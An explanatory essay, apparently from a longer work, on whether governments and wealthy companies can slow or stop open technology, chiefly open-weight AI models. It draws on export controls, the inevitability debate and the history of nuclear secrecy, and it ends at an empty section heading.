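# Whether States and Other Resource-Rich Actors Can Slow or Stop Open Technology

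## What open technology is, and who could restrict it

Technology is open when its makers publish the knowledge, code or designs behind it, so that outsiders can use them and build on them. Much of the software that runs the internet was developed openly, and so was most of artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers at universities and companies posted their papers online, often with the code, and other groups built on them. Governments have sometimes tried to restrict this exchange, usually for security reasons. The stakes are larger with AI because some researchers expect it to become transformative, meaning it would change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. If published work makes transformative AI arrive sooner, an actor who could cut off the publications, or the things that make them useful, might be able to delay it.

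### Degrees of openness

Most developers publish some of their work and keep the rest private. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree. A developer can be open about source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, the capabilities of its systems or its own goals, and can publish one of these while withholding another. Ideas also spread when staff and interns move between laboratories, which Bostrom counts as an important channel. Even the most open companies at the time could have been much more open, for example by installing webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings.

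Bostrom argues that openness about capabilities makes it easier for a government to take over a developer's work, because officials can see when and where to step in. Openness about science and code makes a takeover harder, because it spreads the work over many groups and countries and leaves less of it in one place where a state could seize it.

A published paper shares an idea, often in enough detail for a skilled team to repeat the work with its own data and computers. A trained AI model, by contrast, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines the two main ways to release a model. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights, its tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units the model can process), a full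 description of its architecture and enough code to run it on any input. A closed model takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text.

Releasing a model's weights alone does not make it open source in the traditional sense. Outsiders who have the weights can repurpose the model, but, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, they cannot rebuild it from scratch without the training code and data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data sought by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source. A Swiss public consortium, however, published the weights, data and training code of a national model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access, and *AI Systems as Digital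 Public Goods* (2026) describes a framework that checks a release against 17 components, but a coarser scale is enough for the question of restriction.

| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| None (secret work) | Nothing, apart from leaks and guesses | Nothing is out |
| Hosted closed model | Answers, while the service runs | Access, at any time |
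| Published paper | An idea and often a method | Nothing |
| Open-weight model | A working model to run, copy and alter | Nothing that outsiders have downloaded |
| Fully open model | The same, plus the code and data to rebuild it | Nothing that outsiders have downloaded |

A would-be restrictor has to worry about the right-hand column. Once a developer releases weights, neither the company nor a government can recall them, according to a July 2026 report in the newspaper Dawn. Licences change this less than one might expect. Meta's licence for its model Muse Spark Open requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to have a separate agreement to deploy the model in products, and it binds all users to an acceptable use policy. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls the licence unproven in court and expects many users to ignore it.

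### Who publishes strong models in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. These models are part of the frontier, the most capable models that exist at a given time. Chinese companies have led in releasing open models. Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Zhipu AI and DeepSeek also publish strong models.

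American firms have moved back towards open weights. In mid-October Meta released Muse Spark Open, and a newer company, Reflection, announced Beam. Lambert estimated that without those two models, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have ranked ahead of the best Western one. Amazon (2026) followed on 1 December with Ergo, and its comparison table also lists open-weight models from Nvidia and the French company Mistral. Meta also has a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it unveiled days before releasing Muse Spark Open and keeps closed. According to estimates Mozilla gives, the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months.

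Positions shift with commercial interest, so this list may change. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* (2026), an opinion piece, notes that the closed laboratories sell access to their models and would be giving away their product by releasing them openly. Meta, by contrast, earns its money from advertising, and Nvidia sells the chips that downloaded models run on.

### What AI progress consumes

Economists call papers, code and weights non-rival goods because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Making another copy costs almost nothing. AI progress also needs researchers, chips, electricity, data and money. If it didn't, a state could do little to slow it once the first copy was out.

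Data can be copied as easily as code, but its owners can keep it private. Experienced researchers can't be copied, and new ones take years to train, but researchers can move and take what they know with them. Factories and power stations have to produce each chip and each unit of electricity, and a chip in use in one data centre is unavailable to every other. Money buys all of these and is just as rival, because a developer can spend each dollar only once.

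Using Kimi K3.1 Pro requires both kinds of input. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 5.6 terabytes at the usual two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. Anyone may copy the file, but a machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running it, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* (2026). Three days after launching the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, in July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. It still planned to give the weights away. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, sees a practical reason for this, since other organisations could then run the model on their own machines and spread it far beyond Moonshot's.

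Bostrom concluded a decade ago that if everybody has the same algorithms, unequal access to data and compute (the computing power used to train or run AI) accounts for most of the remaining difference between developers. Openness about ideas therefore makes hardware more important, and Bostrom considered computing power "somewhat possible for governments to control". *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that the United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and that the price of keeping up with the best models at least doubles every year and may rise as much as 3.5-fold. At those rates, the price would be between eight and forty-three times higher after three years.

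The argument holds only while hardware is the scarce input. Bostrom also considered a world in which hardware is plentiful and progress is held back only by a single missing idea. A small group there could add that idea to those already published, and control over chips would come too late.

### The restricting actor

A restricting actor is a government, or a body with comparable resources, that tries to limit others' development of a technology.

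An actor may be able to restrict technology through law, force, money or secrecy. Legal power lets it ban an activity, require a licence for it or punish those who carry on. Export controls, for example, require a government licence to send goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. Force ranges from a police search to sabotage or a military strike. Law and force work best on people and equipment within reach. With money, an actor can buy up chips, hire researchers away from other projects or acquire the firms that employ them, even across borders, as long as the owner is willing to sell. It can also keep its own results secret so that nobody else can build on them, but this works only for knowledge that has not yet got out.

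All four are stronger when the actor controls a chokepoint, an input that has few suppliers and is hard to replace. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that states at the hubs of global networks can cut others off or watch what passes through, and Woodward and Rogoyski apply this idea to AI. In June 2026, a single directive from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models from customers worldwide.

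Whether such an actor is a bad one depends on the observer's position. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS), and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. American planners saw this as a sensible precaution against enemy use, while those whose ships and aircraft relied on the signal saw that another country could cut it off. Russia and China built or revived their own satellite navigation systems, as did Europe, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars.

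A restriction works the same way whatever its motive. If customs officers hold a chip at the border, it doesn't reach the buyer's data centre, whether they fear a weapon or want to protect a domestic manufacturer. Motive can still affect how many people cooperate, since firms, scientists and allied governments are presumably readier to help with a restriction they think is justified. The European response to GPS suggests that their patience is limited even when the intentions are good.

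An actor may also restrict open technology for reasons its critics would consider good. For example, it could share Bostrom's main worry that openness tightens the race to build advanced AI. Suppose making such a system safe takes six more months after everything else is finished. A developer with a comfortable lead can spend the six months, but one with a dozen rivals just behind it may lose its lead by doing so.

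In *I support it only if it's open source*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is sceptical of that route because he doubts that trustworthy gatekeepers exist. He argues that national governments will control the gatekeepers by default, and that no powerful body has a mandate to secure equal access between countries. If a technology is too dangerous to share, he would consider not developing it at all. The two positions differ more over whom to trust with restriction than over how it works.

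Companies can also restrict open technology. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026, a sum of the same order as the cost of the three rival navigation systems. A company of that size can outbid universities for researchers and most countries for chips, and it can restrict others by ceasing to publish. OpenAI released the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1, but from GPT-3 onwards it withheld the weights and kept the training procedures secret. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) records two explanations for the wider industry's shift away from openness. Developers warned that users could strip the safeguards from open models, and observers noted that the secrecy began at about the time the models became commercially valuable. Outside researchers lose the same access whichever explanation is right. Companies cannot lawfully use force, however,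 and their purchasing power lasts only as long as investors keep supplying money. They also remain subject to states, as Anthropic found in June.

A state might not act as a whole. A faction that captures a government acquires its treasury, courts and police, and may use them to keep a technology to itself. One part of a state can also run a programme that the rest does not fully know about. The Soviet Union kept up a large biological weapons programme, with work on anthrax, smallpox and plague, after signing the treaty that banned such weapons. Buterin quotes an account by the author David Hoffman, who thinks the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev must have known of the programme, but also found that a 1990 memo to Gorbachev left out part of the story.

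### Four different outcomes

When people disagree about whether a state can "stop" a technology, they often have different events in mind.

To stop progress everywhere, an actor would have to prevent every capable group from continuing, in public or in secret, and from resuming later. It would need power over every country with the necessary people and machines, or the agreement of those countries' governments.

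Slowing progress everywhere is a weaker result, because the work continues and reaches each milestone later. Restrictions on publishing may not achieve even this. Closed groups duplicate one another's work, but the prospect of exclusive profit can also attract investment that an open field would not. Bostrom therefore found the net effect of a general rule in favour of openness ambiguous, and the same applies to a rule against it. He thought it more likely that a single developer would speed up progress by choosing to publish more.

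A restriction may instead stop progress in one country. People there lose the ability to build the technology, and perhaps to use it, while development continues elsewhere. How much the rest of the world slows depends on how much that country was contributing. Losing a leader's ideas may set other countries back for some time, but losing a follower's may hardly affect them.

Work can also move from public to secret. The Soviet programme is an extreme case, in which a treaty led the laboratories to hide their research, but they did not stop it. In a milder case, OpenAI stopped publishing its models' weights but kept building models. Anyone who measures progress by counting papers and downloads could mistake the move to secrecy for a halt.

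One measure can produce several of these results together. A government that forbids its companies to publish model weights may end open releases at home and drive some of the work into secrecy, while foreign developers keep publishing. The ban would then change little, if at all, when transformative AI first appears anywhere in the world, but it could considerably reduce the number of people able to study it or see it coming.

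## Three views on whether states can stop open technology

Most people who write about restricting technology accept that a government can make work harder for developers within its reach, but they disagree about how much that achieves. Some think somebody will build any useful technology whatever governments do. Others expect a restriction to gain some time, until the people it affects find another supplier or method. Those most confident in restriction point to technologies that looked feasible and valuable but that nobody built for decades.

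### The case that nobody can stop it

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made a well-known case for inevitability in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than human, after which he thought the old ways of predicting events would fail. He argued that governments could not prevent it, even if all of them understood the threat and feared it.

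Vinge argued that every advance in automation gives its owner a competitive edge in business, war or even art, so a law that forbids such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also thought superhuman intelligence could come from AI programs, large computer networks, close links between people and machines, or biological improvements to the human mind. To block all of these routes, a government would have to restrict much of computing and medicine, including work that people were already doing for commercial reasons.

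Vinge's argument is weakest in its assumption that "someone else" will be able to do the work and unwilling to stop. Such a rival almost certainly exists in a field with hundreds of capable groups, but this is less clear for frontier AI, where two countries hold most of the computing power. Even if Vinge is right that a rival would get there first, it may arrive later than the country that gave up would have. If the runner-up is two years behind and keeps working at its old pace, the leader's withdrawal delays the technology's first appearance by about two years.

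Unlike many people who call a technology inevitable, Vinge gave dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also said that if he was wrong, improvements in computer hardware would slow in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. These predictions mostly concern whether the technology is feasible. Its arrival on schedule would be little evidence about whether bans work if no one had seriously tried to ban it.

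Bostrom makes a broader claim, the Technological Completion Conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). He conjectures that humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". A possible technology is one that physical laws and material constraints allow. The conjecture can hold even if a particular machine is never built, as long as another machine provides the same capability.

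In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, gives the example of Charles Babbage's programmable mechanical calculator. Babbage conceived it in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, when electronic computers had already been doing the same work for decades.

Bostrom expects neglected technologies to arrive because general progress makes them easier to develop. As instruments and scientific understanding improve, even a tiny effort becomes enough. On his view, a government that stops funding a field can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but it cannot permanently prevent one unless research in general stops.

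Sandberg adds a reason based on the number of groups able to act, which he and Bostrom call the unilateralist's curse. When any one group can release a technology, a single misjudgment can outweigh everyone else's caution. Suppose that each of *n* groups, deciding independently, has a probability *p* of releasing a technology that none of them should release. The probability that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 per cent, the result is about 10 per cent for two groups, 64 per cent for twenty and over 99 per cent for a hundred. Groups that share information can reduce this risk. A restricting actor could also reduce it greatly by cutting the number of groups able to act from a hundred to two.

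Bostrom allows that his conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or people might never develop it even though research continued. A permanent ban would aim for the second outcome. But nobody could ever show that the ban had succeeded, because even after it had held for a hundred years, someone who believes the conjecture could still expect it to fail later.

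Bostrom gives no date, so the conjecture fits a delay of any length and is a poor guide for a government deciding what to restrict this decade. Babbage's calculator is an awkward example because the delay was so long. Sandberg notes that the workshops of Babbage's time could probably have made the parts accurately enough, yet programmable computing took more than a century to arrive.

The history of simultaneous invention seems to offer firmer evidence about timing. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours ahead of his competitor Elisha Gray, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, by the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) quotes its examples of the steamboat, which had five claimants, and the electric railway, which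 had at least six.

Robert Merton, another sociologist, explained the pattern in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He argued that the solution to a problem becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are looking at it. If so, a state that silenced one inventor would gain very little time.

Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that nobody drew up a matching list of inventions with only one inventor. He looks for studies that counted both single and multiple discoveries. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. Assuming they were on average halfway through, Clancy puts the risk over a whole project at about 2.5 per cent. A study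 of structural biology between 1999 and 2017 found that for 2.9 per cent of the proteins, more than one team had independently worked out the structure. The rate for American patents was about 0.02 per cent, judging by formal disputes over who had invented something first.

Clancy then asks what happens if the original discoverer gives up. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that it is still unpublished after twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). An example from the Cold War provides some support. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had asked everyone in America he thought might help with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier, he learned that they had done a great deal of work on such problems.

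These figures are based on a yearly chance that is the same for every idea and constant over time, but Clancy thinks researchers duplicate one another much more often on ideas they know to be important. Transformative AI is surely one of those, and so many groups are pursuing it that losing any one of them might make little difference. Another group is less likely to find an obscure technique that later turns out to be essential, because nobody knows to look for it.

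Opponents of American restrictions on open models go further and argue that the restrictions backfire. *Model Panic*, published by R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, uses the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic as its main example. The order kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for 18 days. The day after it was issued, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that R Street describes as within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. R Street argues that developers in Jakarta or Nairobi will use what is available and won't commit to something that officials in Washington can switch off.

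Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* applies the same reasoning to a possible ban on publishing weights. Most universities, start-ups and governments can't afford to build a frontier model, so they adapt an open one. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year, and developers had made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. If American firms had to stop publishing weights, more users would move to Chinese models. China would gain influence over technical standards, and its own developers would not slow down.

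R Street also argues that restricting access to a model does little to contain its capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a small number of organisations access to Claude Mythos, which had found hundreds of security flaws in Firefox and other software. Within weeks the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reported comparable results on the same code, using several older open-weight models together. However, Mythos had already found flaws in that code, which may have made the firms' task easier.

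The backfire argument is persuasive as a warning about national advantage, since a government that restricts only its own companies probably sends some of their users to competitors. It is much weaker as proof that nobody can slow AI. Downloads measure whose models people use, and the frontier could advance more slowly even as market shares shift. Just Security acknowledges that downloads alone do not translate into products or revenue. Zhipu released GLM 5.2 a day after the American order, so it must have finished most of the work beforehand. Users also can't switch unless competitors' models are available to them, and R Street itself reports that Beijing appears to be considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models.

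### The case for delay without a permanent halt

Just Security argues that export controls can no longer decide who leads in AI, but that they can still be useful. Controls on chipmaking equipment, for example, continue to impose costs and delays on China. This is a common middle position, and it depends on some inputs being hard to copy.

When a government withholds one of these, buyers who lose their supply will pay more for a replacement. They may develop it themselves, steal it, smuggle it or find another supplier. These are all forms of substitution, meaning that the buyer gets an equivalent of what the government withheld. The restriction therefore works only for as long as substitution takes.

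According to Sandberg, governments could not keep the basic science of nuclear weapons secret, but they could limit access to the raw materials, processes and key components. He adds that political pressure did more than law to sustain these controls. The American attempt to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed because there were no such materials to restrict, and programmers could send algorithms and code across borders over the internet.

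Sandberg concludes from a longer list of cases that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces the rule. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved.

AI falls on both sides of Sandberg's division. Training a frontier model takes a lot of equipment in a few places, while a small open-weight model can run in an office. Demand is strong in both cases, and many governments and companies have a say. His criteria suggest that controls on large-scale training would last longer than controls on published models, though he found that no ban on his list had been completely effective.

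People with money and determination often get round a restriction that stops everyone else. In 1996 the United States barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Privately funded work continued, and some American states offered their own money to keep researchers from leaving, but laboratories that relied on federal grants had fewer options. A 2006 American law stopped banks and card companies from handling payments to gambling sites. Gamblers could still get round it, but the law prevented a large online market from forming around American customers. In AI, wealthy states and companies would probably be the first to replace a withheld input. A restriction could then exclude universities and smaller countries for years while barely delaying the leaders in reaching a new capability.

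Controls may have lasting effects, which weakens the assumption that they wear off. American officials can order inventors to keep a patent secret for national security reasons, and Sandberg reports evidence that such orders reduced later invention and commercialisation even after officials had lifted them. Researchers may have moved to other fields by then, and companies may have built their products around other technologies. Substitutes can also outlast the restriction that prompted them, as the rival navigation systems have outlasted the degraded GPS signal.

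Advocates of the delay view can also defend it easily by keeping it vague, since they can count any ban as a delay, whether it has failed or is still in force. To make a claim that could turn out wrong, they have to say roughly how many years a restriction will last and which developers it will hold back.

### The case that states can stop it for decades

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, thinks people underestimate how often societies have left promising technologies alone. His list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) includes weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet precursor of the internet. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas also lists AI, because early funding and hardware favoured systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He suggests this may have delayed neural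 networks, the basis of today's models, by decades.

Part of Maas's argument is that people remember the terrible weapons that states built and the treaties that failed to prevent them, but mostly forget the weapons that were never built. When a state gives up on a technology, observers tend to assume that it could never have worked. Maas accepts that this was sometimes the reason. In other cases, he finds that the reason was political infighting, diplomatic bargaining, treaty commitments, public pressure or real concern about the risks.

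The research group AI Impacts has looked at a narrower set of cases, which it calls resisted technological temptations. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* defines these as cases in which people had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of harms that would not soon affect them, such as risks to distant people. The group has investigated three such cases and made very rough estimates of what society gave up.

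| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the climate) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, and governments imposed bans or costly rules |
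| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards were slow to accept the risk to volunteers |

In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) thinks that social norms were much of what held technologies back, especially where regulators could enforce them. A company that infected volunteers without approval would face fines and lose its standing with doctors, and it might not survive. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for rejecting something beneficial.

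Nuclear power also shows how a restriction can strengthen itself. Until about 1970, each doubling of the total capacity built reduced the cost per kilowatt by a roughly constant fraction. Then regulation and public opposition reduced construction, without anyone having to withhold uranium or hide the physics. Engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build cheaply, and the resulting high costs discouraged further construction. Korzekwa attributes a tenfold rise in the cost of American plants to safety oversight.

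Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believe that AI much more capable than humans would kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with how much governments already regulate, from enriched uranium and new medicines to hairdressing, which requires a licensing exam in every American state. A ban on more advanced AI could be narrow, with governments monitoring advanced chips and large data centres while people kept using existing chatbots. Most people would hardly notice the ban, because few own dozens of top-end AI chips.

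MIRI also responds directly to Vinge, arguing that a country gains nothing by being first to build a machine that kills everyone, including its own citizens. In MIRI's view, anyone who still thinks the race is unstoppable has failed to understand the threat.

A sceptic can make the same objection to these lists of technologies left alone that Clancy makes to lists of simultaneous inventions. AI Impacts chose three cases that fitted its definition and names eleven more that it considers plausible but has not investigated. To know how often restraint succeeds, one would also have to count the tempting technologies that people built. Some of the best-known examples are also doubtful. Sandberg calls the Chinese bans on sea trade and the supposed Ottoman ban on printing "highly debatable" in their content, length and effect.

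Other cases don't involve restraint. Maas mentions that weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, apparently because nobody had thought of it. This is evidence that a useful idea can take a long time to appear even when no government is holding it back.

Many of the successes were also local. Italy banned nuclear power while France built a great deal of it, and nuclear weapons still exist even though some states gave up their programmes. Hairdressing exams are an even weaker precedent, because an American state can regulate its hairdressers regardless of how China regulates its own.

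Korzekwa's greatest doubt is whether the people who held back had much to gain by going ahead. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been cleaner air, which the owner of a power station can't sell. A vaccine maker might have earned little extra by finishing two months sooner. If the decision-makers stood to gain little, their restraint is less impressive than it looks from the trillions in the table. AI companies can charge for what they build, and Korzekwa expects them to capture its value more easily than the developers of nuclear power or geoengineering could.

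Maas has his own doubts about restraining AI. Past restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before it produced anything useful to sell, when one institution controlled the research, or when the public disliked the idea. He finds these conditions weaker or absent in AI. MIRI's answer to Vinge works only on governments that share MIRI's belief about the danger and hold it firmly enough to give up a possible advantage. A government may understand the argument and still think it is wrong.

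Many of these writers study restraint because they want it applied to dangerous AI, or at least available. But restrictions have also lasted when they were mistaken or self-serving. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because of lobbying by the dairy industry. According to Maas, people in England did not build mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The MIRI authors think that American drug regulation costs more lives than it saves, and Korzekwa thinks the public is gravely mistaken to support the current nuclear safety rules.

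A government with bad motives could use the same methods. It could leave the law uncertain enough to frighten investors, or set up a regulator that is penalized only for its approvals. It could also pressure a few eminent scientists. Korzekwa reports that after a prominent figure broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Perhaps a few people of similar standing could help keep a subject taboo.

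Malign actors may even find it easier to restrict a technology, because those who only want competitors to fall behind can tolerate many leaks, while those who fear that a single AI system could cause a global disaster need a restriction with almost no exceptions.

### Where the views part

These positions are more compatible than they seem. Bostrom's conjecture allows for a sixty-year delay, which would satisfy many people who want AI stopped. The remaining disagreements are mostly about the following questions.

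- Can a state keep a crucial idea to itself, or will others discover or steal it within a few years?
- Can a government prevent the release of capable models when developers in other countries remain free to publish theirs?
- Will frontier AI go on needing so many specialised chips that governments can find and count them, or will better methods bring it within reach of ordinary computers?
- Do researchers who lose their funding, colleagues or freedom to publish carry on elsewhere, or does their work end?
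- How much time does sabotage cost a project that has the money to rebuild?
- Would rival governments all give up an advantage that each of them could sell or use in war?
- Do substitutes arrive soon enough to leave the date of transformative AI, and the list of those who develop it, much as they would have been anyway?

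## Whether scientific knowledge can be kept secret

A state can order people who know an idea to keep it secret, but it has much less power over people who might discover it independently. How long the secret lasts usually depends on when they do. Governments have tried hardest to keep knowledge secret in nuclear physics and in cryptography, the science of codes, and enough of both histories is now public to compare them.

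### The legal tools

Governments ordinarily keep information secret by classifying it. An official decides that disclosing a piece of information would damage national security, marks it with a level such as Secret or Top Secret, and limits it to people whom the government has vetted and who need it for their work. In the United States these rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so they do not cover what a physicist works out at home with no government money or security clearance.

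The rule for nuclear weapons is much broader. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts how nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out in the autumn of 1945 to learn how the atomic bomb worked and publish what they found. They argued that any physicist in any country could do the same using the official American report on the bomb project and the open literature. The War Department disagreed, but its legal position was uncertain. Wartime censorship of the press had been entirely voluntary, according to the article.

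The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a stronger legal basis for secrecy. It treats all data on making atomic weapons or producing their nuclear material as "restricted data" unless officials release them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because nobody has to classify it first. Read literally, the Act covers even ideas that private citizens develop on their own.

Patent secrecy orders apply to inventions that people bring to the government themselves. An examiner passes a sensitive application to defence officials, and if they object, the patent office suspends it and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. Congress revived this power in July 1940 and soon made violations punishable by up to two years in prison, according to *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022). The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended the power to peacetime, with one-year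 renewable orders and a right of appeal. Between 2005 and 2015 the office received 5.8 million applications and issued 1,171 secrecy orders, or about one for every 5,000 applications.

Export controls cover knowledge by defining "export" broadly. Under American rules, giving controlled technical information to a foreigner counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people are in a laboratory in Boston. Their employer may need the same licence as it would to send the documents abroad. Published information and basic research intended for publication are generally exempt, so the rule mostly affects companies with trade secrets and does not restrict most university science.

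### The physicists' attempt, 1939–40

Scientists tried to keep nuclear physics secret before any government did. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking since 1933 about a chain reaction, in which a neutron hits an atomic nucleus, which releases more neutrons that hit other nuclei. In January 1939 he learned that neutrons could split uranium. If each split released enough new neutrons, a bomb might be possible.

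The historian Weart reconstructs Szilard's plan in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, and the editors would delay printing them. Meanwhile the manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark.

The plan came close to working. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to hold back his group's papers if the majority wanted it. A rival group in Washington and two prominent British physicists also agreed. Szilard's friends also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly all important American physics papers.

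Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused because its members disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would comply, and feared losing credit and the research money that came with it. A careless American news release added to their worries by suggesting that others had already announced their discovery. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the group's estimate that each split released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but their estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

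A second attempt succeeded a year later, when German troops were overrunning France. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors and asked them to send papers on fission to his committee before publication. He promised that withheld papers would eventually appear in print with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission, with no government involvement. It was too late to stop one important paper, in which two Berkeley physicists had just described the first step towards making plutonium without noticing that it had anything to do with bombs.

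The most valuable result the Americans withheld may have been a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and Fermi and a graduate student had found that carbon would work. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

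That is possible, but the German project had other weaknesses. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes the German scientists as divided (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). When the armaments minister asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. The missing figure also misled allied scientists in Britain, who continued to regard carbon as an unlikely choice.

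### What the silence gave away

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed during the war that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. He inferred that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one, according to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books. He had already sent his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb.

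Flerov reasoned correctly, but his letter may have changed nothing. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. By October 1941 a spy had given Soviet officials better information, a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, but they had not acted on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and the head of the secret police suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 and made it a crash programme only after the United States had shown everyone at Hiroshima that the bomb worked.

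The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. It is hard to say how much of this delay was due to secrecy, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had given the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their designers copied it.

Holloway believes that Soviet physicists could have gone ahead without the spies, though more slowly. In 1941 two of them calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium, using a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, had published after wondering whether he should. Peierls and a colleague used the same paper to convince the British government that a bomb was feasible. Much of the Soviet delay also had nothing to do with scientific knowledge, since in August 1945 the country didn't know where it would get its uranium.

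The hydrogen bomb is a better guide to what unbroken secrecy could achieve. Fuchs had attended one early meeting on it, but the ideas he reported were misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller device of a different design nine months later, and in November 1955 it tested one with features similar to the American design. The American lead was about three years, no longer than its lead with the atomic bomb. By then, however, Soviet physicists had a nuclear industry to support them, which they had lacked in 1945.

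Soviet secrecy kept the Americans from knowing how long their atomic lead would last. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* explains that decisions about diplomacy and demobilisation depended on the length of that lead. Holloway (1996) notes that the United States had very little information about the Soviet bomb project in the late 1940s and that estimates of its completion date varied widely.

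### What outsiders could work out

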